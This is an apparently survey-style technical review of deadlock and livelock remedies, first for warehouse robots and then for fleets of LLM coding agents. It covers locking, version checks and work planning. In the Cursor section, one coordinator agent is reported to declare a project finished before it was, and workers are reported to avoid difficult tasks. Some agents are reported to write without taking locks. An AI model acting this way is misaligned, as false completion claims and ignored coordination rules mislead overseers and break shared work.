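Bold letters mark a robot at its goal. After step 4, B has just reached its goal, so A outranks it and pushes it down the corridor until A reaches cell 3. Then B outranks A and pushes it back. After step 8, the robots are where they were after step 4, and the cycle repeats.

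If A had stepped into cell 5 instead of cell 2 in step 7, B would have driven past, and both robots would have reached their goals in step 8. But cells 2 and 5 are equally close to A's goal, and the program keeps no record of having made the same choice before.

### Getting out of the loop

One simple remedy, used by Tao and colleagues, is to record how often each robot pushes each of the others. Once the count for a pair reaches a limit, the pushed robot tries its options in random order the next time it is pushed. In the corridor, B pushes A twice in each cycle. With a limit of two, A would choose between cells 2 and 5 at random in step 11, so it would have a 50% chance of choosing cell 5 and ending the livelock. If it chose cell 2, it would get another chance four steps later.

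The counter also shortens trips that would have succeeded anyway. With 100 robots on a simulated warehouse map, the last robot finished 36% later without the counter than with the best limit that Tao and colleagues tried. On a map with random obstacles, the difference was 4%. Randomness also makes the results less predictable. Over ten runs of one case on the random-obstacle map, the standard deviation of the last robot's finishing time was 13% of the average, compared with 0.3% in the warehouse.

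A dead end needs a different remedy, because a robot pushed there has no options to shuffle. Tao and colleagues use swap detection, which they take from *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023). When one robot blocks another, the program looks ahead to see whether pushing would drive the blocker into a dead end, and whether each robot is closer to the other's goal than the other is. If both are true, the robots need to change places, and the program checks whether the pushing robot can back up to a junction with at least three exits. If it can, the program reverses that robot's list of preferred cells, so the robot retreats and the blocker follows it out. For example, if A is at the dead end in cell 1 and B is stuck in cell 2, B would back up towards the junction at cell 3.

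Tao and colleagues tested the counter and swap detection, separately and together, on five maps with 5 to 100 robots. The counter alone raised the success rate only slightly. Swap detection alone resolved most of the deadlocks but left some livelocks. Every run succeeded with both remedies, but there is no proof that the combined method will always work.

A more systematic remedy is to check whether the fleet has already been in the same arrangement. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) describes how a planner called LaCAM does this. LaCAM plans the whole trip before any robot moves, using PIBT to generate each step, and stores every arrangement it reaches. If PIBT generates a stored arrangement, LaCAM forces one or more robots into particular cells and runs PIBT again. In the corridor, it would detect that step 8 repeats step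 4 and would eventually try sending A into cell 5. LaCAM finds a solution whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none, but its routes can be far from the best.

Jain and colleagues add a more local check. If a robot hasn't reached its goal and is in the same cell as a few steps earlier, with the same robots around it, the search backtracks and plans that robot's moves differently.

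The fleet can also switch to another planner. Okumura and colleagues saw livelocks in their tests and proposed PIBT+, which runs PIBT for as many steps as the longest single trip would take on an empty floor. By then most robots should have arrived, and a second planner that is sure to find a solution takes over from the robots' current positions. The remaining problem is usually easier, but PIBT+ may not be faster than using the second planner from the start.

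### Tests in simulation and on hardware

Tao and colleagues tested a version of PIBT that accounts for turning. A warehouse robot often has to rotate before it can drive off, so it may still be in its cell after it has agreed to leave. On the simulated warehouse map, their method planned trips for 70 robots in 0.17 seconds on average, while the optimal planner took 5.8 seconds. It also solved every test with 1,000 robots, in under three seconds each. Their earlier version, without the counter and swap detection, still solved 92% of the tests with 1,000 robots, so a simple right-of-way rule is usually enough on a large, regular floor. The counter and swap detection added only 0.27 milliseconds to each planning step.

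Tao and colleagues also simulated a factory with single-lane branches, using realistic acceleration and turning speeds. Their method got the last robot to its goal 23% sooner than plain PIBT with 10 robots and 20% sooner with 20. Much of this gain came from routes with fewer turns.

Their hardware test was much smaller, with three TurtleBot4 robots on a 6-by-6 grid. Under plain PIBT, two of them deadlocked after about five seconds, because one kept requesting the other's cell and the other had no room to yield. The third reached its goal after 41 seconds. With the new method, all three arrived within about 36 seconds. This shows that the deadlock can happen on real robots, but a single task with three robots gives little evidence of how often it does.

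In *db-LaCAM*, Moldagalieva, Okumura and colleagues (2025) extended PIBT and LaCAM to robots that can't stop or turn freely, such as cars with trailers. They found that their version of PIBT could livelock in tight spaces, so they added LaCAM's search. In simulation, the combined planner took 20 seconds to plan for 50 robots on a problem that two competing planners failed to solve. They also ran its plans on hardware, with ten flying robots in one experiment and four cars with trailers in the other.

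### Language models and learned policies

Some planners use a neural network to choose each robot's next move. They often get stuck in crowded spaces, and Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMDR*, use a language model to get them moving again:

1. The network plans the next 16 steps in simulation.
2. The language model reads the positions from the first four steps. It looks only at robots that fail to reach their goals in the plan, and at those near them.
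3. It picks out robots that are standing still or wandering, which covers both deadlock and livelock, and groups those that are close together.
4. For each group, it chooses one of two strategies. Either the robot farthest from its goal goes first while the others yield, or all the robots move away from the centre of the group.
5. PIBT turns the strategy into moves without collisions for the next 16 steps, and then the model checks again.

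The language model therefore only has to recognise the problem and set the priorities. Seo and colleagues tested this approach in simulation on a warehouse map, with 300 trials per setting and a limit of 512 steps. The table gives the share of trials in which all robots reached their goals with each of three neural planners.

| Planner | 32 robots, alone | 32 robots, with LLMDR | 64 robots, alone | 64 robots, with LLMDR |
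|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHC | 28% | 94% | 1% | 83% |
| DCC | 58% | 93% | 14% | 74% |
| EPH | 52% | 90% | 6% | 68% |

These are large gains, but LLMDR adds both a language model and PIBT to the planners, so comparing it with the planners alone can't show how much of the gain is due to the language model. The rule-based planner that solved 92% of Tao and colleagues' tests with 1,000 robots used no language model. The maps, movement rules and time limits differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a good right-of-way rule could account for much of LLMDR's improvement. LLMDR may also call the language model up to 32 times in a 512-step trial.

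Robots can also learn to avoid deadlocks by trial and error. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) trained simulated warehouse robots this way and compared them with robots that followed fixed rules. The learned policies did better on complex, congested layouts, especially when the robots trained together but acted independently. On simpler layouts, or where robots had plenty of room, the fixed rules remained competitive and needed less computation.

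Jain and colleagues are more sceptical of learning on its own, writing that the best search-based planners consistently beat purely learned ones, including on the number of robots they can handle. Their own planner combines the two, with a neural network suggesting moves and PIBT and LaCAM preventing collisions and deadlocks. In crowded simulated spaces, it found better routes than a leading version of LaCAM. Initial training took about 100 hours on a graphics processor, and each new map took another four to eight. That may be acceptable in a warehouse whose layout rarely changes. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a learned policy can beat a simple fixed rule and still lose to a planner that searches ahead.

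None of these studies tested its method in an operating warehouse. Most measured whether a fleet could complete one set of trips, but a warehouse depends on how many deliveries it makes per hour, and the two measures can differ a lot. A livelock like the one between A and B counts as a failure if both robots have to park, but it may barely reduce deliveries if each robot gets a new destination as soon as it arrives.

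## Locks and version checks on shared resources

A robot standing in an aisle physically blocks other robots, but an agent editing a file or database record does not keep other agents out. In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents writing to one shared entry with no safeguard silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials.

Databases have two standard remedies: locks, which make agents wait, and version checks, which reject writes based on outdated data. Both can guarantee serializability, meaning the result matches what the agents would have produced working one at a time in some order.

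### Two-phase locking

Agents can leave related items inconsistent if they lock each item only while changing it. Suppose two price lists must always agree, and both give a price of $100. Agent A has to raise the price by $10 and agent B has to halve it. Each agent locks a list, changes it and unlocks it before moving on to the other list. A raises the first list to $110. B halves that to $55 and halves the second list to $50. Then A raises the second list to $60, so the lists disagree. If one agent had finished both lists before the other started, both lists would show $55 (A first) or $60 (B first).

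Two-phase locking prevents this by forbidding an agent to take any new lock once it has released one:

1. Before reading an item, the agent takes a shared lock on it. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same item.
2. Before changing an item, it takes an exclusive lock, which keeps everyone else from reading or changing the item.
3. If another agent holds a conflicting lock, it waits.
4. It keeps all its locks until it needs no more, then releases them.

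In the version Lyu and colleagues describe, agents hold every lock until the task is finished, so no other agent sees half-finished work. In the example, A can't release the first list until it has also locked the second, so B can't get in between.

To see why this works in general, call the moment when an agent gets its last lock its lock point. Suppose A and B need the same item, at least one of them changes it, and A gets it first. A must release the item before B can lock it, and by then A has taken all its locks:

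```
A's lock point < A releases the item < B locks the item ≤ B's lock point
```

The same holds for every item both agents need, so the agent with the earlier lock point always goes first. The result is the same as if the agents had worked one at a time in the order of their lock points.

### How locking deadlocks, and the standard cures

Under two-phase locking, agents hold some locks while waiting for others, so they can deadlock. If A locks the first price list and B locks the second, each ends up waiting for the other. Locking the lists in a fixed order would prevent this, but two agents can also deadlock over a single file. Suppose both take shared locks, read the file and decide to change it. Each now needs an exclusive lock, which it can't get until the other gives up its shared lock. Lyu and colleagues found that LLM agents often deadlock this way, because they read widely at the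 start and try to write later. Taking the exclusive lock before reading would avoid this, but the agent would have to know in advance that it was going to change the file.

When the program that grants the locks finds a loop in the wait-for graph, it can pick an agent, undo its changes, release its locks and make it start over.

A simpler method is a time-out, in which an agent that has waited too long releases its locks and restarts. But a long wait may be caused by a slow agent rather than a deadlock. If agents normally hold locks for minutes, a short limit restarts agents that would soon have had their turn, while a long one leaves real deadlocks in place until it expires. As with back-off, the waiting times need some randomness.

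Expiring locks lapse unless the holder finishes or renews them in time, so they free a resource whose holder has crashed, which neither a loop search nor a time-out on waiting does. The system in *Token Coherence* (2026) gives an agent 30 seconds by default, then restores the last saved version and releases the lock. The paper reports that this can discard a valid change that the model is still generating. The limit is shorter than the median Claude Code turn, so an agent that held such a lock for a whole turn would lose it more than half the time. The surrounding software can renew the lock while the agent's process is running, but then an agent caught in a loop never loses it.

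An agent that hasn't noticed its lock has expired may also write after another agent has taken over. To prevent this, the system can number each lock it grants and have agents attach the number to their writes. The resource then rejects any write with a lower number than the highest it has received.

Age-based rules prevent deadlocks by using agents' start times to determine which agents may wait for which others. An agent that has to restart keeps its original start time.

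| Rule | An older agent wants a younger agent's lock | A younger agent wants an older agent's lock |
|---|---|---|
| Wait-die | The older agent waits | The younger agent releases its locks and restarts |
| Wound-wait | The younger agent releases its locks and restarts | The younger agent waits |

Under wait-die, agents wait only for younger agents, and under wound-wait, they wait only for older ones. Both rules prevent circular waits, as numbering resources does. The oldest agent never has to restart under either rule. Once it finishes, another agent becomes the oldest, so every agent eventually gets a turn.

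Wait-die and wound-wait both restart agents that were not deadlocked. Suppose an agent that started at 10:00 wants a file that another agent, which started at 10:05, has locked for one more minute. Under wait-die the older agent waits for that minute, while under wound-wait it forces the younger one to restart and lose its work.

### Version checks

With version checks, also called optimistic concurrency control, agents don't take locks while they work:

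1. Every item has a version number, which goes up with each change.
2. The agent reads whatever it wants and records the version of each item.
3. It prepares its changes in a private copy.
4. When it has finished, the system compares the recorded versions with the current ones.
5. If they all match, the system saves the changes. Otherwise, it rejects them and the agent tries again with the current data.

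The comparison and the save must happen as one step, so that no other write can come between them. If the check succeeds, everything the agent read is still current, and the agent could have done all its work at that moment with the same result. The outcome is therefore the same as if the agents had worked one at a time, in the order they passed their checks.

A version check must cover everything the agent read, not just the files it changed. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads `utils.py` and then writes code in `main.py` that calls a function from it. Meanwhile, another agent renames the function. No other agent has changed `main.py`, so a check on that file alone would accept code that no longer works.

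Agents never wait for locks, so they cannot deadlock. If the system rejects a whole task, another agent must have succeeded in the meantime, so the group is still making progress. But the system can repeatedly reject an agent's long task because agents with short tasks keep finishing first.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to coding agents in a system called STORM. STORM checks each write to a file instead of waiting until the task is done. A rejected agent gets the current file, a summary of what changed and a list of other outdated files, so it can revise its work instead of starting over. But checking each write separately means other agents can read a half-finished change. Two agents can also keep invalidating each other's work, so STORM briefly reserves a file for an agent whose write it has just rejected.

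### The cost of waiting

Suppose an agent working alone completes one task every T minutes, and spends a share f of that time holding a lock that every agent needs. Each task occupies the lock for fT minutes. Only one agent can hold it at a time, so the group can't complete more than 1/(fT) tasks per minute, compared with 1/T for one agent:

```
group output ÷ one agent's output ≤ (1/(fT)) ÷ (1/T) = 1/f
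```

This limit doesn't depend on the number of agents. If f is 25%, a hundred agents can do at most four times the work of one.

While one agent holds the lock, the others wait in a queue. If n agents request the lock together and each holds it for time h, the first doesn't wait and the last waits (n − 1)h, so the average wait is h(n − 1)/2. With 20 agents that each hold the lock for 45 seconds, the average wait is just over seven minutes.

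*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with simulated agents that worked on separate customer orders but shared one global lock. The average wait was 15 milliseconds with two agents, 105 with eight, 564 with 16 and 2,369 with 64. The queue formula fits the two smaller runs if each agent held the lock for 30 milliseconds, and the two larger runs if each held it for 75, so the jump between eight and 16 agents probably came from longer holds as well as a longer queue. The waiting was unnecessary, since no two agents needed the same order. The paper's own system, which coordinates each order separately, had no waits in this test.

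### The cost of retrying

Let s be the probability that an attempt passes its version check, and E the expected number of attempts. The agent always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − s it fails and has to begin again:

```
E = 1 + (1 − s)E, so E = 1/s
```

If every attempt has the same chance of passing, an agent with a 50% chance needs two attempts on average, and one with a 20% chance needs five.

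An agent's chance of passing the version check falls quickly as it reasons for longer and reads more files. In the earlier example, other agents change the data once every ten minutes on average. If an agent works for t minutes and reads k files that each change at that rate, independently of one another, the chance that none of them changes is e^(−kt/10).

| Files read | Time from reading to check | Chance of passing | Expected attempts |
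|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 milliseconds | 99.999% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 61% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 14% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 0.7% | 148 |

Most files change much less often than this, and an agent that revises its work can retry faster than one that starts over. But the number of files and the time are both in the exponent, so a method that works for a database can fail for an agent that reads a whole repository.

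Version checks perform worst when every agent wants to update the same item. If n agents read it at the same time, only the first to finish passes the check. If the rest keep retrying in step, the last one needs n attempts, so the group takes as long as it would have by working in turn. The group also makes n(n + 1)/2 attempts in total, so eight agents make 36 attempts instead of 8. Mohammadi and colleagues saw the first round of this pattern in a test where agents called GPT-4o-mini between reading and writing an order. Version checks rejected all but one write per run, which meant three rejections with four agents and seven with eight. Lyu and colleagues found that, on tasks designed to cause conflicts, locking was barely faster than taking turns and version checks were slower.

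Adding agents can reduce total output. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) tested the PostgreSQL database at its strictest setting, which aborts transactions that might break serializability. Throughput peaked at 1,120 transactions per second with 16 workers and fell to 310 with 128, as aborts increased and workers competed for access to the database's internal records of which transactions had read what data. A lock alone would have limited throughput without reducing it.

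Khan compared token use on three simpler workloads, including one designed to produce almost no conflicts and another designed to produce constant ones. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A form of version checking increased token use by about 8% on one workload, with no clear increase on the others. These figures don't show which method completed more work.

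### Twenty agents at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, tried both methods while developing large groups of agents. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the first attempt, in which all agents had equal roles and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives the figure as one to three.

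If the lock was the bottleneck, the group did the work of about 1/f agents, where f is the fraction of each agent's working cycle that required the lock. An output of two or three agents' work means that f was between a third and a half. Using the later figure, f could have been anywhere from a third to one. If something else also slowed the agents, f was smaller. With an output of two or three, each of the 20 agents would have been working only 10% to 15% of the time, which fits Lin's account of the waiting.

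Lin reports that agents held locks on a shared status file too long and sometimes failed to release them. Updating the file takes a fraction of a second, so the agents were probably holding the lock while they reasoned, or after they no longer needed it. Some crashed while holding a lock, some tried to take one they already had, and others changed the file without taking the lock. More prompting did not help.

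Many of these failures happened because the model had to manage the lock. Ordinary software could instead claim the task, release the lock, and refuse any write made without it. Yang and colleagues make a similar point, that agents need to be much more capable to manage locks themselves than to work under a system that enforces them. But even with better software, the 1/f limit still applies if agents reason while holding the lock.

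Cursor then switched to version checks, which can decide whose change goes through. Lin calls them "simpler and more robust", though according to the later post they did not eliminate the agents' confusion. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so work went on for long periods without progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy, not to version checks, and Cursor then divided the agents into planners and workers.

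This is a company's own account. Lin gives no output figure for version checks and doesn't report testing both methods on the same tasks.

### How much to lock

Locking smaller pieces, such as one function instead of a whole file, reduces waiting, but agents often turn out to need more than they asked for. In *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) tested this with 30 pairs of coding tasks, running each pair three times under four arrangements. In two of them, a planning model declared in advance which parts of the code each agent would change. The strict version reserved all these parts at the start and made agents with overlapping claims work in turn. The flexible version reserved only the parts an agent was sure to need and let it add others from its declaration later.

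| Arrangement | Joint success | Runs in which agents worked in turn |
|---|---|---|
| No claims | 23.3% | 0% |
| Strict claims | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Flexible claims | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| Always in turn | 50.0% | 100% |

Strict claims more than doubled joint success, but mostly by making the agents take turns, even in 93% of the runs where the benchmark expected no conflict. The flexible version let more agents work at the same time, but 46 of its 90 runs stopped because an agent tried to change something outside its declaration. In 45 of those, the agent had declared a different part of the same file. The system had no way to approve a reasonable extension, so a version that could do this might do well. The confidence intervals are wide because the pairs come from only seven tasks, and Nikolaev estimated the speeds without running agents in parallel.

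Shorter locks can fail to prevent conflicts. In a simulated test by Mohammadi and colleagues, four agents tried to cancel or modify the same orders. With a separate lock for each read and each write, the agents broke the order rules 4.91 times per run, compared with 4.97 times without locks. An agent would read an order, release the lock while planning, then write a change based on an outdated reading. Holding the lock from the read through the write prevented every violation, but the agents waited 112 milliseconds on average because the lock also covered the simulated planning.

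### Why LLM agents are a poor fit

The longer an agent reasons, the longer other agents wait under locks, and the more work it has to redo when a version check fails. In another test by Mohammadi and colleagues, one call to GPT-4o-mini made all the other agents wait about 700 milliseconds, and real tasks can take many such calls.

Both problems get worse when an agent reads many files. An agent that searches an entire repository takes shared locks on every file it reads, and nobody can change those files until it finishes. With version checks, a change to any of them can cause a rejection, even if the change doesn't matter. Lyu and colleagues give the example of another agent adding a log line to a notes file. The first agent's plan is still fine, but neither method distinguishes this change from one that would invalidate the plan.

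Irreversible actions are a problem for both version checks and locks. Version checks require an agent to keep its changes private until the check passes, but an agent repairing a live server cluster has to apply a change to see whether it works. Locks let the agent act directly, but loop detection, time-outs and age-based rules all break a deadlock by making an agent restart, and that agent can't take back an email or payment it has already sent.

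Mohammadi and colleagues partly solve this by holding back irreversible actions until the system has checked the agent's work. The agent gets a message that its email is queued and carries on. In 500 trials where the agent's work was later cancelled, no emails went out, whereas all 500 did without protection. But irreversible actions have to be labelled correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails as reversible, 300 of the 500 went out. Queuing also doesn't help when the agent needs to see the result before it can continue.

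### Where they still work

Locks suit short steps with no model call inside them, such as claiming a task. If a program needs 50 milliseconds to claim a task that takes ten minutes, f is 1/12,000 and even a hundred agents would hardly ever wait. Short locks can still cause delays if agents use them constantly. Lin reports that too many agents were running the same Git command at once, and notes that Git and the build tool Cargo both rely on shared locks.

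Version checks suit long tasks that rarely overlap. In STORM, a manager first gives each agent its own files, so the checks only have to catch the remaining conflicts. On a benchmark of 16 software projects, four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests. Agents that worked in separate copies and merged them afterwards reached 63.8%, and a single agent reached 66.4%. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM again beat separate copies but scored slightly below a single agent. STORM scored highest with all three models when every test counted equally, which gives large projects more weight.

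STORM also did better with more agents. Raising the maximum from two to eight increased its average score with Sonnet 4.6 from 71.3% to 87.1%. Total running time stayed at around 13 hours, while the cost rose from $199 to $429. The researchers did not compare STORM with locks, so these results don't show which works better once the agents have separate files.

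## Dividing and scheduling the work in advance

Locks and version checks apply when several agents want the same resource. Planning ahead is meant to prevent that. A person, a program or another agent gives each agent a scope, meaning the files or resources it is expected to change, and sets an order for merging the finished pieces. If no scopes overlap and every agent stays inside its own, no agent overwrites another's work or waits for a file that another holds. Agents can still break each other's code, because they rely on many files that they don't change.

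### Separate scopes and separate copies

In Claude Code's experimental agent teams feature, one session leads and others work as its teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that two teammates editing the same file will overwrite each other's changes, and advises users to give each teammate a different set of files. An Anthropic course recommends running tasks that have to share a file one after another in a single session. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a lead agent similar advice and also tells it not to hand off the task it needs next, since it would then have to wait for the result.

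Such scopes work only if agents follow instructions. Giving each agent its own copy of the project is more dependable. In Git, this is usually a worktree, which Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes as a separate working directory with its own files and branch. An edit in one worktree doesn't reach the others until somebody merges it. Agent teams don't put teammates in worktrees, but according to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, Claude Code's `/batch` command splits one large change among 5 to 30 agents with a worktree each.

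Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested how much it helps to give each agent its own copy of the code. A manager agent divided the work among several engineer agents. In one version, the engineers shared a workspace, and the manager assigned them different files and warned them not to interfere with each other. In the other, each engineer had its own worktree. The table gives the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two benchmarks: Commit0-Lite, in which agents write Python libraries from a skeleton, and PaperBench, in which they write code to reproduce a research paper.

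| Benchmark | One agent | Team, separate files by instruction | Team, separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

On Commit0-Lite, the manager can identify file dependencies from the skeleton, and instructions alone helped a little. PaperBench provides no such structure, so the manager has to decide how to divide the work from the paper's text. On that benchmark, a team in a shared workspace did slightly worse than a single agent.

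Changes from different worktrees can still conflict when the manager merges them. In Geng and Neubig's system, the engineer whose change conflicts must fetch the latest code, resolve the conflict and submit again. Before dividing the work, the manager adds any placeholder functions the engineers will need, so that all copies start from code that runs. It also tells the engineers not to change certain files that many parts of a project share.

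### Planners and task lists

Someone also has to decide when each task can start. In agent teams, the lead writes a shared task list, and teammates can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. A file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark a finished task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it.

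In Geng and Neubig's system, a manager agent draws a graph of the tasks and assigns each task only when everything it depends on has been merged. It gives files that depend on each other in a circle to the same engineer agent, because if two engineers split them, neither could start.

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) describes a system that releases each file to be written as soon as the files it needs are complete. This can be faster than sorting the files into layers and finishing each layer before starting the next. Suppose one agent has to write file A, which takes ten minutes, and then B, which needs A and takes one minute. Another has to write C, which takes one minute, and then D, which needs C and takes ten. With layers, nobody can start B or D until both A and C are finished, so the job takes 20 minutes. If each agent can go straight on to its second file, the job takes 11.

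Cursor arrived at its planners and workers by trial and error. In the first version, a planner wrote the whole plan, an executor handed out the tasks, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. Lin reports that the slowest worker held up every round, and that the plan couldn't adapt to problems discovered along the way. Cursor then combined the planner and executor into one agent that ran continuously. This agent also had to review code, merge changes and check on workers, and it began to pause at random, do tasks itself and declare the project finished before it was.

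In the final version, a root planner writes no code and hands parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide their parts further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the repository without contacting other workers, and reports to the planner that requested the task. The planners keep planning as reports come in. Cursor used planners and workers to build a web browser from scratch, an experiment that Fortune (2026) covered in January. Lin writes that hundreds of workers pushed changes to one branch "with minimal conflicts".

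### The BUILDPLAN algorithm

Cursor's planners are language models, so the same project may get a different plan each time. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, uses an ordinary program that always makes the same plan from the same tasks. Each task comes with a list of the files it will write and a list of what it consumes, meaning the parts of other files that its code relies on. The algorithm, BUILDPLAN, then works as follows:

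1. Draw an arrow from one task to another if the first writes something that the second consumes.
2. Give each file an owner, the first task on the list that writes it.
3. Flag every task that writes a file owned by another task, and every task with an arrow pointing to it. The agents on these tasks will need special instructions.
4. Choose a merge order in which all arrows point forward, known as a topological order. To do this, repeatedly take the first task on the list that has no unmerged task pointing to it. If the arrows form a loop, drop one of them.
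5. Go through the tasks in merge order and put each into the earliest batch where no other task writes any of the same files. Tasks in the same batch can run in parallel.

Suppose there are three tasks. T1 writes `api.py`. T2 writes `billing.py` and consumes `api.py`. T3 writes `api.py` and a help page.

| Task | Arrows from | Flagged because | Place in merge order | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
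| T1 | none | not flagged | 1 | 1 |
| T2 | T1 and T3 | it consumes `api.py` | 3 | 1 |
| T3 | none | T1 owns `api.py` | 2 | 2 |

T1 and T3 both write `api.py`, so both have arrows to T2, which must merge last. T1 is first on the list, so it owns `api.py` and merges first. It also goes into batch 1. T3 writes the same file and has to go into batch 2. T2 writes only `billing.py`, which nobody else touches, so it joins T1 in batch 1:

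```
Batch 1:      T1 (api.py)    T2 (billing.py)
Batch 2:      T3 (api.py, help page)
Merge order:  T1 → T3 → T2
```

T2 therefore runs at the same time as T1, even though it relies on the file that T1 is changing. The batches account only for overlapping writes, and the arrows affect only the merge order and the instructions. T2's agent may finish its billing code before either change to `api.py` exists, and then have to wait for both to merge. The code will work only if the agent's instructions already described the new `api.py`, or if somebody revises it before the merge. Starting T2 after T1 and T3 would be safer, but then all three tasks would run one after another.

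T3's agent has a different problem. In Muku's tests, agents in its position had to leave the owned file alone and put new work in a separate file. That may work for a new function, but not for a bug fix in `api.py` itself.

Muku claims that if the declared scopes are accurate and the arrows form no loop, agents running at the same time never write to the same file, and no task merges before one it depends on. Neither guarantee means that the combined program works. *ATM* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' plans before they write, says so explicitly. The system's first check establishes only that agents write to different places. A second check looks for agents that read what others write, but it can find only the reads and writes that agents declared or the system observed.

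The algorithm also doesn't always find the fewest batches, because doing so is NP-hard. Suppose four tasks with no arrows between them write file a, file c, files a and b, and files b and c, in that order. The first two tasks go into batch 1. The third shares file a with the first, so it goes into batch 2. The fourth shares a file with a task in each batch, so it goes into batch 3. Pairing the first task with the fourth and the second with the third would take only two batches.

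### How NP-Bench tested the plans

Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares agents with no coordination, agents that get a warning once a teammate's edit touches a relevant file, and agents with a plan from BUILDPLAN. The first test used nine scenarios with scripted agents and real Git merges, and the second used live coding agents. A trial succeeded only if the changes merged without conflict and the combined code passed a check.

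| Test | No coordination | Warnings | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine scripted scenarios | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Live runs, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Live runs, GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Live runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Without coordination, the only scripted scenario that succeeded was a control in which the tasks were unrelated. Warnings worked as well as planning when one task followed another, but came too late when agents edited at the same time. Planning got a perfect score, but the script made agents avoid a clash whenever the planner had flagged their task. The scripted scenarios therefore test whether the planner finds the clashes, not whether real agents would follow the plan.

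In the live runs, one agent renamed an invoice field and changed it from dollars to cents, while another wrote code to add up invoices. They worked in different files, so Git found no conflict, but the total was wrong unless the second agent used the new field. Without a plan, the second agent never used it. Its copy of the project didn't contain the change, so a better model would not have helped.

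This difference is large, but it is probably weak evidence about scheduling. The agents already had separate files, and merging changes to separate files gives the same code in either order. The difference more likely arose because the plan described the new field exactly, while the warning said only that a teammate might be editing something. Muku deliberately made the warnings vague, arguing that real ones are, and acknowledges that the test doesn't separate the effect of the information's timing from that of its level of detail. Testing a detailed warning that arrives late, or the same details without a schedule, would help to separate them. The plan also required somebody to settle the new field's name and units before either agent started.

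Muku built the planner, designed the scenarios and wrote the scopes by hand, so an independent test with scopes taken from ordinary task descriptions could turn out quite differently. The live agents did respect their scopes, and Opus 4.8 complied in all five runs where it had to keep out of a file. But with only five runs, the true rate of violations could be as high as 43%, and staying out of one named file is an easy rule to follow.

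### Scopes that software enforces

Nerveplane, the tool that contains Muku's planner, only advises agents on where to work. Claim Plane, the system behind the strict and flexible claims that Nikolaev compared, can block any change outside an agent's scope. In the design Nikolaev describes, a separate program called a broker carries out the agent's file operations. Before adding anything to a flexible claim, the broker checks the addition against the other agents' current claims. An agent that can reach the files without the broker could bypass these protections.

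The benchmark predicted conflicts in half of the 30 pairs in Nikolaev's test. On these pairs, strict claims raised joint success from 3 of 45 runs to 27. On the other half, joint success was 18 of 45 runs with or without claims. Strict claims therefore stopped agents from interfering with each other but didn't make their code better.

Making the agents always take turns gave exactly the same joint success on both halves. Nikolaev estimates that a pair would need 181 seconds when taking turns and 188 seconds under strict claims. Strict claims amounted to taking turns on these tasks, but the model cost of simply taking turns was about a quarter as high, mainly because no planning model had to write declarations first.

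Flexible claims better separated the runs with an expected conflict from those without one. They made agents take turns in 30 of the benchmark's 45 runs with an expected conflict, and in only 6 of the other 45. But the declared scopes were too narrow, which caused many of the flexible runs to stop early. Of the 45 blocked changes with recorded line numbers, 15 were within ten lines of a region the agent had declared, and 30 were farther away. Wider scopes would have blocked fewer changes but overlapped more often, so more agents would have had to take turns.

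The agents also had help they wouldn't get in practice. The benchmark selected the code they saw first based on where its reference solutions changed the code. Muku's agents may have stayed in their scopes partly because a person had chosen scopes that fitted the tasks.

### Roles in Anthropic's game-building swarms

Anthropic tried a looser way of dividing work in its game-building swarms. The basic prompt told agents to form teams and work together. Another prompt told them which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the CEO and told agents that joined later to take assignments from it. Anthropic reports that these prompts made little difference and that the games were bad in all three versions.

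Cursor, by contrast, says that giving agents separate roles solved most of its coordination problems. The two accounts may be compatible, because Cursor also gave each worker a narrow task and its own copy of the repository. An agent assigned only a role, such as artistic direction, still has to work out which files to leave alone.

The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. The share of pull requests that the agents merged fell as swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, most steeply with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

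Anthropic's sharing score measures how much of an agent's files other agents wrote, with more weight given to files that are mostly the agent's own work. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and others wrote the rest, the score is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. A low score, as with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, means that the agents kept to their own files, as a planner might have told them to. Sonnet 5's success with shared files suggests that agents can also get changes merged without dividing the files this way.

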